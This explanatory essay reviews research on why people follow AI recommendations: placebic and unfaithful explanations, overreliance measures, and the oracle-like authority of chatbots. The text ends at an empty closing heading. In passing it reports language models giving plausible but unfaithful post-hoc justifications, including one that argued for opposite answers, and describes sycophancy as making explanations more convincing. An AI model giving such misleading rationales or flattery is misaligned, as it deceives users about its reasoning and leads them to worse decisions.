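# Why people follow an AI's recommendation when they cannot check its reasons

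## What a stated reason is and what trust in it means

AI systems that recommend something usually add a reason. A shopping site puts "because you viewed this" under a product, a diagnostic program highlights part of a scan, and a chatbot such as ChatGPT can follow any suggestion with a paragraph on why. A stated reason is whatever a system tells the user about why it recommends something, whether or not it is true. Explainable AI, the research field that tries to make such systems' outputs understandable, began partly in the hope that reasons would help people follow good advice and reject bad advice. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) reviews the experiments and finds that reasons mostly failed to do this, and often made people follow the advice more even when it was wrong.

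A small invented case shows where the trouble lies. A traveller asks a chatbot for a hotel in a city she does not know, and the chatbot recommends the Harbour. It might add any of these:

- "Because it is the right choice for your trip." This is empty. It repeats the recommendation in the form of a reason, which researchers call a placebic explanation.
- "Because breakfast comes free." This is false. The Harbour charges for breakfast.
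- "Because it is five minutes' walk from the station." This is true, but distance played no part in the choice. The model picked the Harbour because it stood first in a list that a search tool returned.
- "Because I am aligned with you." AI researchers call a system aligned when its goals match those of the people it serves. The traveller has no means of finding out whether this one's do.

Any of the four might make her more willing to book, even the empty one, as experiments with a photocopier queue and a nutrition app suggest.

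### Plausible, faithful, verifiable

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished two properties of explanations that earlier work had often conflated. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. A third property, verifiability, matters at least as much to someone about to act on advice. A reason is verifiable if the user has the means to check whether it is true.

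A reason can be convincing, faithful or checkable without being the other two. "Because I am aligned with you" may convince the traveller, though she cannot check it and it did not produce the recommendation. "Because the Harbour came first in my search results" would be faithful, but it sounds like a poor reason for choosing a hotel, and she cannot see those results. "Because its name has seven letters" is easy to check, but it is unconvincing and had nothing to do with the choice.

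The walk from the station is a plausible and verifiable reason, but not a faithful one. The same is true of the free breakfast, which is also false, as a call to the front desk would show. A verifiable reason can be false, but checking it can show that it is.

Checking a reason is also different from checking the advice. The traveller can confirm the five-minute walk on a map and still not know whether the Harbour is a good hotel. Fok and Weld use "verification" for the stronger check, establishing that the answer itself is right. In their example, an AI system outputs that a path exists from the entrance of a maze to the exit. A person who sees only "yes" must either believe it or solve the maze, but if the system also draws the path, the person can trace it to confirm the answer. Tracing can't refute the answer, because another path may exist even if the drawn one runs through a wall.

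Most of the explanations that researchers have tested list the features that weighed most in a prediction or highlight words in a review. Fok and Weld tabulated 29 tests of explanations from earlier studies and judged that the explanation let people verify the answer in only five. In those five, people working with the AI system did better than either people or the system alone. The same was true in three other tests, but people in those did as well when they saw only the recommendation and a confidence score. Fok and Weld classified the tests themselves, already knowing the results, so the match is probably closer than a blind classification would have produced. Still, the pattern supports their claim that, for a single decision, whether an explanation helps someone check the answer matters more than whether it is faithful.

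Faithfulness matters more when someone needs to know how the system works. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual basis. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may base a legal decision on grounds the model never used. The judge cannot detect this by reading closely. They argue that human judgement of an explanation measures plausibility, since a person who could tell by inspection whether the explanation matched the model's workings would not have needed it.

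### Trust, reliance and two rates

Trust is a user's belief that the system's advice is good, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is the user's act of following or rejecting the advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and insist on separating the two, partly because people sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) likewise argues that questionnaires are a poor way to measure behaviour, and that attitudes are hard to infer from what people do.

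How much people say they trust an AI is loosely related to how often they follow its advice. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between participants' scores on a trust scale and how often they followed the AI's advice was 0.425, so the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of the field, noted several studies in which people's questionnaire answers did not match their behaviour. A finding that users "trusted the system more" after seeing a reason is therefore weak evidence of how they would act.

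Because some advice is wrong, studies need to measure separately how often users accept correct advice and how often they accept wrong advice. Following wrong advice is called overreliance, and rejecting correct advice is called underreliance. The gap between the two acceptance rates reflects discrimination, the ability to accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. If a reason raises both rates by the same amount, people follow advice more often but are no better at telling whether it is correct.

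The first rate can look very good on its own. In *Whom are you Explaining to, and Why?*, a talk on recommender systems, Tintarev reports a case in which people were right 94% of the time when the system was right, but wrong 75% of the time when it was wrong.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, measured both rates with and without extra explanation. Their 240 participants judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with help from an AI verdict that was right for exactly 75% of the cars. One group saw the verdict alone. Another also saw what the model had concluded from the photographs and from the technical specifications separately, with a written explanation for each verdict. The share of right advice that people accepted was 67.8% in the first group and 77.4% in the second. For wrong advice the figures were 56.2% and 64.6%. The gap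 between the rates hardly changed, from 11.6 points to 12.8. (The rise for wrong advice rests on fewer trials, and the test across all four groups in the experiment could not confirm it.)

The better-informed group did make more correct decisions, 66.9% against 61.8%, because they agreed more often with a system that was usually right. Somebody who accepted every verdict without looking at the cars would have scored 75%. If the verdicts had been right only 40% of the time, and each group had kept its rates of agreeing with right verdicts and with wrong ones, the extra information would have lowered accuracy from 53.4% to 52.2%.

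People do not accept too much advice in every setting. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) pooled more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and fake video detection, and looked at cases where the AI contradicted the person's first judgement. People switched to the AI's answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong. These rates are far below those for the used cars, partly because they exclude cases where the person and the system already agreed. The researchers used signal detection theory, which separates general willingness to accept advice from the ability to tell right advice from wrong, and found that people fell short on both. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly measures two losses separately, one from following advice too often or too rarely and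 one from failing to tell cases apart. People who reject too much good advice may benefit from any reason that makes them more willing to follow advice, even an empty one, as long as the system is reliable enough to justify it.

### When a reason should change someone's mind

Whether a reason should persuade the traveller depends on how much more likely the system is to give that reason when its advice is good than when its advice is bad. Statisticians call this a likelihood ratio.

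Suppose 70% of the chatbot's hotel recommendations are good, and it attaches "the right choice for your trip" to 95% of the good ones and 95% of the bad ones. In 100 recommendations, the traveller would see the phrase on 66.5 good ones and 28.5 bad ones, on average. Since 66.5 out of 95 is 70%, the phrase doesn't help her tell whether a recommendation is good.

Now take a reason that the chatbot attaches to 90% of its good recommendations and 30% of its bad ones. It would appear on 63 good ones and 9 bad ones, so the chance that a recommendation carrying it is good is

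0.70 × 0.90 / (0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.30) = 0.63 / 0.72 = 87.5%.

The same calculation is quicker in odds, where 7 to 3 beforehand times a likelihood ratio of 3 gives 7 to 1. A missing reason is also evidence, because only 7 of the 28 recommendations without one are good, which lowers the estimate to 25%. The likelihood ratio can be below one. If a system gave its most confident justifications for 60% of good advice and 90% of bad, hearing one should lower the traveller's estimate to about 61%.

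The traveller hears one reason, once, and cannot see how often the chatbot gives it for good hotels and how often for bad ones. A reason she can check can still help her. Suppose the chatbot adds "five minutes' walk from the station" to every recommendation. The phrase alone is no evidence, because it is equally likely to appear whether the hotel is good or bad, which gives it a likelihood ratio of one. But if the claim is true of 90% of the good hotels and 30% of the bad ones, she can get evidence by checking a map. Her confidence that the hotel is good then moves to 87.5% if the claim holds and to 25% if it fails. She cannot check "Because I am aligned with you" in this way. She knows only that the chatbot output the sentence, and a chatbot with bad advice can output it just as easily.

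People do not reliably apply this test. Mishra and colleagues chose their cars so that the verdicts from the photographs and the specifications agreed just as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right, which fixed the likelihood ratio of agreement at one. Showing participants the agreement still raised their acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and of wrong advice from 62.5% to 75.0%, though the wrong-advice figures come from only eight cars. Relying on agreement was a reasonable habit, since it is often informative outside the laboratory and nobody had told the participants that it was uninformative here.

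A stated reason can pass the test without being faithful, because it can be good evidence about the advice even if it is a false account of where the advice came from. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. The highlights always give a false picture of how the model reached its answer, but users do better with them because the sensible-looking ones come with right answers.

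### Why a system always has a reason to give

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. It responds to "why?" in the same way, usually producing a post-hoc explanation, one generated after the answer to justify it. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out that this process has no access to a record of how the answer came about. The explanation can sound good without one. In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) attribute this fluency to training on enormous quantities of human writing and then on people's ratings of the model's responses. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the cost of accuracy, also makes explanations convincing, because people more readily accept explanations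 that match what they already believe.

In one example from Agarwal and colleagues, a model justified opposite answers to the same question. The question was whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" was plausible, with "implausible" as option A and "plausible" as option B. The model chose B and explained that throw-ins are common in football and that a player like Silva could take one. With the labels swapped, it chose B again, which now meant "implausible", and explained that goalkeepers or defenders usually take throws and midfielders like Silva do not. A reader who knew little about football and saw only one of these explanations might accept it.

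Such explanations do carry some information. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), language models predicted how another model would behave, and seeing that model's explanations corrected roughly a third of their wrong predictions in the best cases. But this result is an average, and the readers were machines, so it does not help a person decide whether a particular explanation is informative. The ease of the conversation may make that harder to judge. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues observe in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models* that chatbots are black boxes to most users but converse smoothly, and that this combination makes it difficult to match trust to how trustworthy the system is.

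Designers, for their part, want explanations for reasons that pull against one another. Tintarev's talk reproduces a list of seven purposes from a 2022 handbook chapter that she wrote with Judith Masthoff:

| Purpose | What the explanation is for |
|---|---|
| Transparency | showing how the system works |
| Scrutability | letting users tell the system that it is wrong |
| Effectiveness | helping users decide well |
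| Efficiency | helping users decide faster |
| Persuasiveness | getting users to try or buy |
| Trust | raising users' confidence in the system |
| Satisfaction | making the system easier or more pleasant to use |

A reason that appears with good and bad recommendations alike can make an explanation more persuasive without making it more effective. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue. Persuasiveness and effectiveness can also conflict when nobody is trying to sell anything. In a 2012 study, Tintarev and Masthoff compared explanations of film recommendations. Some gave only the film's genres and its average rating from other users, while others were tailored to the reader's tastes, for instance by mentioning that the film belonged to a genre the reader disliked. People were more satisfied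 with the personalised explanations but made worse decisions with them, so a film service that judged its explanations by customer satisfaction would have kept the less effective ones.

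## Reasons with no content: the photocopier and the nutrition app

The best-known evidence that an empty reason can influence people comes from a study that did not involve computers. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) argued in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* that people often respond to the form of a request without attending to its meaning. They tested this on 120 adults who came to use a library photocopier at the City University of New York.

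When someone had put their papers on a photocopier and was about to pay, an experimenter walked over, mentioned having 5 pages (or, in other trials, 20), and asked, "May I use the xerox machine?" Some people heard only this question. For others, the experimenter added "because I'm in a rush" or "because I have to make copies". The reason about making copies adds no information, because almost everyone who asks to use a photocopier wants to make copies.

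The researchers counted the favour as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as large if the experimenter had more. These are the numbers who agreed:

| What the person heard | Small favour | Large favour |
|---|---|---|
| No reason | 9 of 15 (60%) | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| "because I have to make copies" | 14 of 15 (93%) | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| "because I'm in a rush" | 15 of 16 (94%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |

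For small favours, the empty reason worked as well as the real one. Langer and colleagues argued that people habitually say yes to a favour that comes with a reason, and don't examine the reason when little is at stake. For large favours, the empty reason made no difference. The real reason seemed to help, but that result fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Two further experiments used written requests. In one, 40 secretaries received a memo that asked them only to send it back to Room 238, which did not exist. The researchers had already gone through secretaries' wastepaper baskets and found that most memos were unsigned requests. Nine of the ten secretaries whose memo was an unsigned request returned it, compared with 18 of the 30 who got it in other forms.

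In the other experiment, the researchers posted a meaningless questionnaire to doctors and to people from the Manhattan telephone directory. When the covering letter took a form the researchers considered familiar, doctors returned the questionnaire more often (55% against 32%), but the other group returned it less often (20% against 37%). Langer and colleagues suggested afterwards that these people were used to a different kind of letter. They may be right, but a similar explanation could have been found for almost any result.

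### Retellings, replications and a rival reading

In the photocopier experiment, half of the 40 people who heard the empty reason refused. Popular accounts tend to leave out the large favours. In *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), the statistician Andrew Gelman quotes a marketing professor who credits the result to "the power of the word", meaning "because". He also quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who wrote that people accepted almost any statement with the general form of an explanation.

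The samples are also small. The famous jump from 60% to 93% for small favours amounts to five more people complying. Gelman puts the standard error of that 33-point difference at 14 points, so it is a little over two standard errors from zero, and it is one of many comparisons the researchers could have made. Across all 120 people, the empty reason raised compliance by 12.5 points, with a standard error of 11. The claim that empty reasons work for small favours but fail for large ones has weaker support than the small-favour result, because it rests on a 33-point difference with a standard error of 19.

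Gelman looked for replications and found only a partial one, by Folkes. *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1985) reports three more experiments at copying machines. In the first, with 82 people, fewer agreed when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick". The next two, with 42 and 96 people, did not reproduce the original results. Folkes concluded that people do think about the reason they hear. Langer and colleagues replied that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not", which is consistent with their original table but hard to prove wrong.

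Folkes's results suggest that "I have to make copies" may not be an entirely empty reason. A listener may take "have to" as a sign that the speaker is under some obligation, whereas "I don't want to wait" expresses only a preference. If people heard the first sentence as a polite signal of need, they were responding to its meaning. Langer and colleagues allowed for this possibility when they conceded that their subjects might have been thinking about something other than what the researchers considered relevant.

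This reading matters for AI because the inference is reasonable between strangers but baseless with software. A person who bothers to give a reason may well need the photocopier more than one who just asks to use it. Giving a reason would then be evidence of need, even if the reason itself contained no information. An app that prints "because" under every recommendation gives its users no such evidence.

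The library and an app also differ in the consequences of accepting an empty reason. People who gave way at the photocopier made no obvious mistake, because letting someone copy five pages first took only a minute or so and there was no correct answer to miss. Someone who follows an app's advice because of an empty reason may end up with a worse choice than they would have made themselves.

### The nutrition app

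In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) applied the photocopier design to an app that recommends meals. They asked 30 people, all with a background in IT, to plan a diet for an imaginary 47-year-old mother who worked as a nurse and wanted to lose four to six kilograms in three months. Salad was her least favourite food, and she wanted to eat something else if that didn't affect the result too much. Participants typed in her details, and the app then offered a recommended meal and alternatives for breakfast, lunch and dinner, with a salad as the recommended lunch.

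Ten people used the app without explanations. Another ten saw placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The last ten saw what the researchers called real explanations, which described how the algorithm used age, weight and height to calculate calorie needs, and how certain each recommendation was.

| Number out of 10 who... | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
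|---|---|---|---|
| agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| felt they had understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Perhaps the strangest result is in the middle row, where eight people felt that they understood the algorithm after reading text that told them nothing about it, compared with six in the group that read a detailed account. The detailed account was no truer, because the app was a clickable mock-up with no algorithm, and the calculations and certainty scores were invented. Participants could not discover this, and neither kind of explanation gave them good reason to trust the app.

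With ten people per group, Eiband and colleagues described their results without testing them for significance. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.005 for the difference in trust between the placebic group and the group without explanations, so chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. For the salads the p-value is about 0.09, which is much less convincing. The trust question was also one of ten on the questionnaire, and with ten questions, the largest gap will sometimes be large by chance.

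A bigger problem is that some of the placebic text had content. When the app showed the meals, the placebic group read that "you will reach the best result with the recommendation", since the algorithm had calculated it. The part about the algorithm is empty, but the promise of the best result is a claim about the salad. It was directly relevant to participants' decision, because the mother would accept salad if avoiding it slowed her progress too much. The group with real explanations also read this promise, but the group without explanations did not.

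The participants' own accounts suggest that the promise of a better result influenced their choices. All four people in the placebic group who chose the salad said they wanted the best possible result for the mother. Three of the six who rejected it said they knew the algorithm promised a better result but did not want to override her tastes. In the group with real explanations, the four who chose the salad cited the system's high certainty. The group without explanations had been given no reason beyond the app's recommendation to think the salad would work better than the other meals, and all ten said they avoided it because she disliked it.

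So the salad choices may show only that people respond to an unsupported promise. The promise may have affected the trust scores too, since participants filled in the questionnaire afterwards. To isolate the effect of an empty reason, the experiment would have needed another group that saw the promise without the words about the algorithm.

### Where empty reasons help and where they backfire

Later experiments suggest that an empty reason is most likely to work when people give up little by following the advice. It tends to have no effect or backfire when people have already formed a view, when the reason looks wrong to them, or when they need to learn something from it.

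The best evidence that a reason with no content can affect behaviour comes from *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning* (Ooge, Kato and Verbert, 2022). In the study, 37 pupils aged 13 to 18 used Wiski, a website that recommended maths exercises. After each of five exercises, pupils could take one of three recommended exercises or choose their own from the full list. Twelve pupils saw a real explanation, which gave an estimate of how many attempts they would need and showed how many their peers had needed. Another twelve read that the site recommended an exercise "because this is what Wiski's algorithm calculated". The remaining thirteen saw only the recommendation.

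The pupils given the empty reason did not report more trust than those given no reason, and their median ratings of the site's competence and integrity were the lowest of the three groups. Yet they accepted more recommendations than the pupils given no reason (p = 0.039 one-sided, or roughly 0.08 two-sided). The empty reason seems to have changed what pupils did without making them feel better about the site, which is the reverse of what a designer might fear from a soothing but empty text.

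Ooge and colleagues suggest that the pupils given no reason may have gone back to the full list because it showed how difficult each exercise was, which served as a kind of explanation. Some pupils who saw the empty sentence complained that it did not tell them why the exercise suited them, but one wrote, "Wiski says that the algorithm recommends the next exercise thus I trust the algorithm". Two of the pupils who had received no explanation believed they had.

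People who have already made up their minds are harder to persuade. In *My, my, how can I resist you?* (2023), Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked 80 people to guess whether each of ten old Eurovision songs had come first or last. The participants then saw predictions presented as an AI's and could change their answers. There was no real AI, and the researchers set the predictions to be right only half the time. Half of the participants also read explanations that ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics. These explanations had content, but Spillner and colleagues call them bogus, meaning plausible but not faithful.

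Seven of the 40 people with bogus explanations switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with ten of the 40 without. A gap of three people is well within chance, so it doesn't show that the explanations made people less likely to switch. On average, both groups switched in only 8% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them. Before the AI's predictions appeared, people in the explanation group also took longer over their first answers and got more of them right (70% against 63%), so they may have had less reason to switch.

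The people with bogus explanations nevertheless reported slightly more trust, with a median of −0.22 against −0.55 on a scale from −2 to 2, although only 31 people completed that questionnaire. Most of those who commented on the explanations found them plausible, and none noticed that some explanations mentioned the singer's delivery, which the AI could not have known from the text it supposedly received. The mismatch between trust and behaviour was therefore the reverse of the one in Ooge's experiment, and both experiments were too small to show which is typical.

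Some people may also find any added text off-putting. In *The Drawback of Insight*, Pias, Akter and colleagues (2024) showed 225 people blurred photographs with labels that supposedly came from an AI. One group saw bare labels such as "This is a trophy." Another read "This is a trophy because it looks like a trophy", and a third read a description of the cup and its base. People who were less at ease with technology, or who scored higher on neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low mood), agreed more with the bare labels than with either kind of explanation. People low in neuroticism agreed about equally with all three. Pias and colleagues propose leaving out explanations for users who agree more without them. But one label in five was wrong, and they did not report agreement with right and wrong labels separately, so more agreement may have meant more mistakes.

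An explanation that clashes with what the user can see does worse than an empty one. In an experiment on video recognition, *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020) compared accurate explanations, inaccurate ones and none, with the AI's answers equally accurate in each case. People agreed with the system least when its explanations were inaccurate. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), random explanations of a moderately accurate classifier lowered people's stated trust below the level for no explanation. For the most accurate classifier, both random and better explanations lowered trust, perhaps because even the better ones did not resemble human reasoning. People in both experiments had something to compare the explanation with, whereas "Because the algorithm calculated it" gives them nothing to compare, so they cannot notice a mismatch.

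The mere presence of an explanation can still affect whether people follow an AI's recommendation in some settings. *The Response Shift Paradigm to Quantify Human Trust in AI Recommendations* (2022) reports on hundreds of people who answered a question, saw an AI's recommendation and then answered again. Accurate recommendations moved their answers most. The presence of an explanation had the next largest effect, and its quality did not necessarily matter. People paired with an inaccurate AI paid more attention to the quality of its explanations, which suggests that they began to read them critically once the advice looked doubtful.

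Empty reasons made no difference in a task where people had to learn. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) ran one of the larger experiments on placebic text, with 189 participants. Participants practised choosing the age at which a fictional person should start claiming US Social Security, the state pension. After each choice they saw the right answer, and two of the three groups also read an explanation from an AI agent. A placebic explanation read, "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual." The useful version explained that the person would live long, so waiting would bring larger monthly payments.

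Everyone then took a test without help. People who had read useful explanations missed the best age by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 for those who had read empty explanations and 2.87 for those who had read none. Shymanski and colleagues considered the difference between empty text and no text small enough to treat the two as equivalent. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) describes their earlier experiment with chess puzzles, in which people likewise learned more from "This forks the king and rook with your pawn" than from "This move is the most advantageous."

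People were as satisfied with the agent when its explanations were empty as when they were useful. But the empty explanations did not make people more satisfied with their practice than no explanations did, which the researchers had expected. The experiment measured learning and satisfaction and gave participants no advice to accept or reject, so it did not test whether an empty reason would make them follow a bad recommendation.

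### Empty text as a baseline

Researchers usually test an explanation by comparing it with no explanation. Eiband and colleagues proposed also comparing it with a placebic one, much as a drug trial compares a drug with a sugar pill. In their study, two people trusted the app when it gave no explanation, nine when it gave a placebic one, and ten when it gave a real one. Most of the apparent benefit of the real explanations could therefore have come from having any text on the screen.

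Comparing a real explanation with an empty one can also show that content matters. In Ooge's experiment, pupils who saw the real explanation scored higher on a combined measure of trust than those who saw the empty one, though not on the one question that asked directly whether they trusted the recommendations. Without the placebo group, the experiment could not have shown whether pupils cared about the estimate of their attempts or were just pleased to see an explanation.

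Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, applied the idea to explanations written by language models. In tests involving forecasts of a household's electricity use, explanations did not improve accuracy on any of five tasks, but they did raise confidence. Using a placebic control, the researchers attributed this rise to the presence of text, not its content. However, the readers in these tests were language models standing in for people, so the result is weak evidence about human users.

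The usefulness of a placebic baseline depends on its wording. The sentence about the trophy describes a resemblance that people could look for in the blurred photograph, while the one on the maths site states only that an algorithm ran. The nutrition app's placebic text included a promise of a better diet. Comparing a real explanation with text like that would hide any effect of the promise, because both groups would have read it. A fair control must include every claim made with the recommendation and leave out only the information meant to support it.

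Eiband and colleagues also suggested that an app might use empty explanations as placeholders until it had collected enough data about a new user to give real ones. Ooge and colleagues advise against this because the pupils who read the placebo explanations gave the site the lowest median rating for integrity, though the difference was not statistically significant. A simpler objection is that an app has the least data about new users, so empty explanations would encourage them to follow its advice when that advice is likely to be at its worst.

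## Advice followed without any reason: oracles, ChatGPT and the case for track records

People often follow AI advice that comes with no explanation. In Mishra's used-car experiment, participants who saw only the AI's verdicts accepted more than half of the wrong ones. Some would have made the same mistakes alone, but the result raises the question of how much an answer alone can influence people.

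### Film details and trick questions

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, came close to testing answers given without reasons. They asked people six questions about visual details in films, such as what vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. They chose details people seldom write about online so that their language model, Step 3.5 Flash, would nearly always get them wrong. They also told it to answer briefly. It answered that Monica drives a 2007 Fiat 500, but she drives a blue Toyota Aygo.

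In the first experiment, with 314 people, those without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined only 6%. Across the experiments in which mistakes carried no penalty, people without the AI got 27.5% of the questions right and people with it got 9.2%. In the one experiment that measured confidence, when no money was at stake, people working alone averaged 29.6 out of 100 and people with the AI averaged 75.9. The fall in correct answers means that some people must have given up right answers they knew or could have reached, rather than only using the AI's guesses to fill gaps in their knowledge.

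When there is no penalty for a wrong answer, people have little reason to leave a blank, so the drop from 36% to 6% is not in itself a mistake. Three further experiments put money at stake for half of the participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In one of these, which repeated the rule beside every question, people with the AI declined 8% of the questions, got 16% right and got 76% wrong, for an average loss of 36 cents over six questions. People without the AI declined 41% and got 27% right, for a loss of about 3 cents. The money did make people with the AI more careful, since they consulted it less often and got more answers right than those with no money at stake. In the last experiment, the AI's answers appeared on the screen unrequested, and the effect was just as large.

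Capraro told IBM that this looked "more like outsourcing the judgment altogether" than like weighing a second opinion. But the participants couldn't know how bad this AI was at these questions. Outside the experiment, a chatbot's answer about a film is often right. Three leading chatbots the researchers tried were frequently correct on five of the six questions, though all three failed on Monica's car. Nobody has yet tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" as much when the AI is usually right. The experiments also didn't include a group that saw the same answers with reasons, so they can't show how much difference a reason would have made.

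In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) compared how people treat right and wrong answers from the same chatbot. They used seven questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

Of the 359 participants, 121 worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others. This second group opened the chatbot on a little over half of the questions. When they did, they followed right answers 92.7% of the time and wrong answers 79.8% of the time. Each answer came with a short rationale, so these figures don't show how often people follow advice given without a reason.

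The 79.8% also overstates how far the chatbot changed people's minds, because its wrong answers were the ones that people tend to give anyway. Accuracy gives a better measure:

| Questions | Share answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot available | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available, with the right answer | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available, with the wrong answer | 31.5% |

These figures include the questions on which people did not consult the chatbot. If having it available did not affect accuracy on those questions, consulting the chatbot raised accuracy by about 46 points when it was right and lowered accuracy by about 27 points when it was wrong.

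The chatbot was right about half the time, so people with access to it averaged about 51%, slightly better than those who worked alone. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, and they accept that deferring to a statistically better system can be the best policy. Here deferring helped slightly, but people could easily have done better by checking the answers. Anyone who thinks the ball costs 10 cents can add up the prices, get $1.20 and see the mistake.

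People with access to the chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77% against 65%). Their confidence did not fall significantly when it gave them more wrong answers, so they seem not to have noticed how unreliable it was. In a later experiment, Shaw and Nave paid people for right answers and told them after each question whether they were right. The chatbot's wrong answers still lowered accuracy, though the feedback and the money may have weakened the effect.

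### Preferring a human adviser

People can be influenced by an AI even when they say they would rather not consult one. The psychologist Andreas Kappes and his colleagues at City St George's, University of London, ran investment experiments with more than 1,250 people. According to *Неприязнь до штучного інтелекту не зменшує його впливу на людей*, an article on the Ukrainian news site Ракурс, most participants initially said they preferred advice from a person to advice from an AI. They then made an investment decision with real money at stake, received a recommendation from a randomly assigned human or AI adviser, and could revise their decision. They moved about as far towards the AI's recommendations as towards the human ones. The researchers compare this to learning styles, since someone may prefer videos but learn more from text.

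Other investment experiments have found that human and AI advisers differ in influence. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), people chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was always the better deal. A chatbot promoting the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by more than 20 percentage points, and one promoting the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. Human advisers with a financial incentive to promote a fund had significantly less effect. The chatbot was just as influential when the researchers presented it as the bank's own and disclosed the bank's interest. In the field experiment *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), by contrast, customers of a large European savings bank were more likely to follow advice when a human banker had the final say over it than when it came from the AI alone, especially for riskier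 investments.

These experiments differ in too many ways to settle whether people or machines are more persuasive. Greubel's participants, for instance, could exchange messages with the chatbot, so it could offer arguments. But Kappes's result does show that distrusting AI in general does little to stop people from following a particular recommendation. In other experiments, too, trust and reliance were only loosely related.

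### Opacity and oracles

The anthropologist Webb Keane and the computer scientist Ambuj Tewari, both at the University of Michigan, propose that advice can gain authority from having no visible reason. They make this argument in an article for *The Conversation* that *Fortune* republished in October 2026 and the Romanian news site Financiarul summarises. A language model produces its answer through an enormous number of simple additions and multiplications, governed by numbers called weights that are set by automatic training on vast amounts of text. Even when a company publishes the weights, so that anyone can inspect each step, it is nearly impossible to follow how the steps lead to a particular answer. Keane and Tewari argue that this opacity is one reason people see authority in such systems.

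Keane and Tewari compare chatbots to oracles, which people have consulted on questions that seemed beyond their own judgement or knowledge. Some Hindus, for example, seek guidance from the Ram Shalaka, a grid of 15 by 15 squares. The user puts a finger on a random square, and a fixed counting procedure leads to a verse from a sixteenth-century retelling of the *Ramayana*, which serves as the answer. Christians have similarly opened the Bible at random and read the passage they found as a reply. Keane and Tewari think chance makes such an answer seem free of anyone's self-interest, and that the answer gains authority because its link to the procedure is unexplained.

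The user of the Ram Shalaka can see every step of the procedure, just as a programmer can inspect published weights, but she can't see why it should lead to good advice. She is right that nobody with an interest in her decision picked the verse. But a random verse is just as likely to come up whether or not it suits her situation, so its likelihood ratio is one and it tells her nothing about what to do. A chatbot's answers can carry a great deal of information, but the company that trained it may have a stake in what the user does.

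Keane and Tewari's modern example is Ask Delphi, a 2021 website on which an AI system answered moral questions. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington built it, and it received three million questions within weeks. People asked whether they could lie to spare someone's feelings, and whether they could set off a nuclear bomb to save their own child. The researchers had not meant it to be a moral authority but worried that users would treat it as one. A writer for *The Verge* argued that its name encouraged them to do so. Keane had already discussed "godbots", chatbots that answer moral dilemmas from religious texts, in the University of Michigan's *Are you there, AI?* (2023).

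The three million questions put to Ask Delphi show that people were curious about it, but not that they followed its answers. The question about the bomb reads more like a test of the system than a request for help. Keane and Tewari say they are not claiming that ChatGPT is a new Delphi or that most people think AI is divine. Testing their interpretation would require an experiment in which the same advice came from systems that seemed more or less mysterious. The experiments on films and trick questions did not vary how mysterious the AI seemed, and participants may have followed it simply because they expected it to know the answer.

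### How hiding a reason can persuade a rational person

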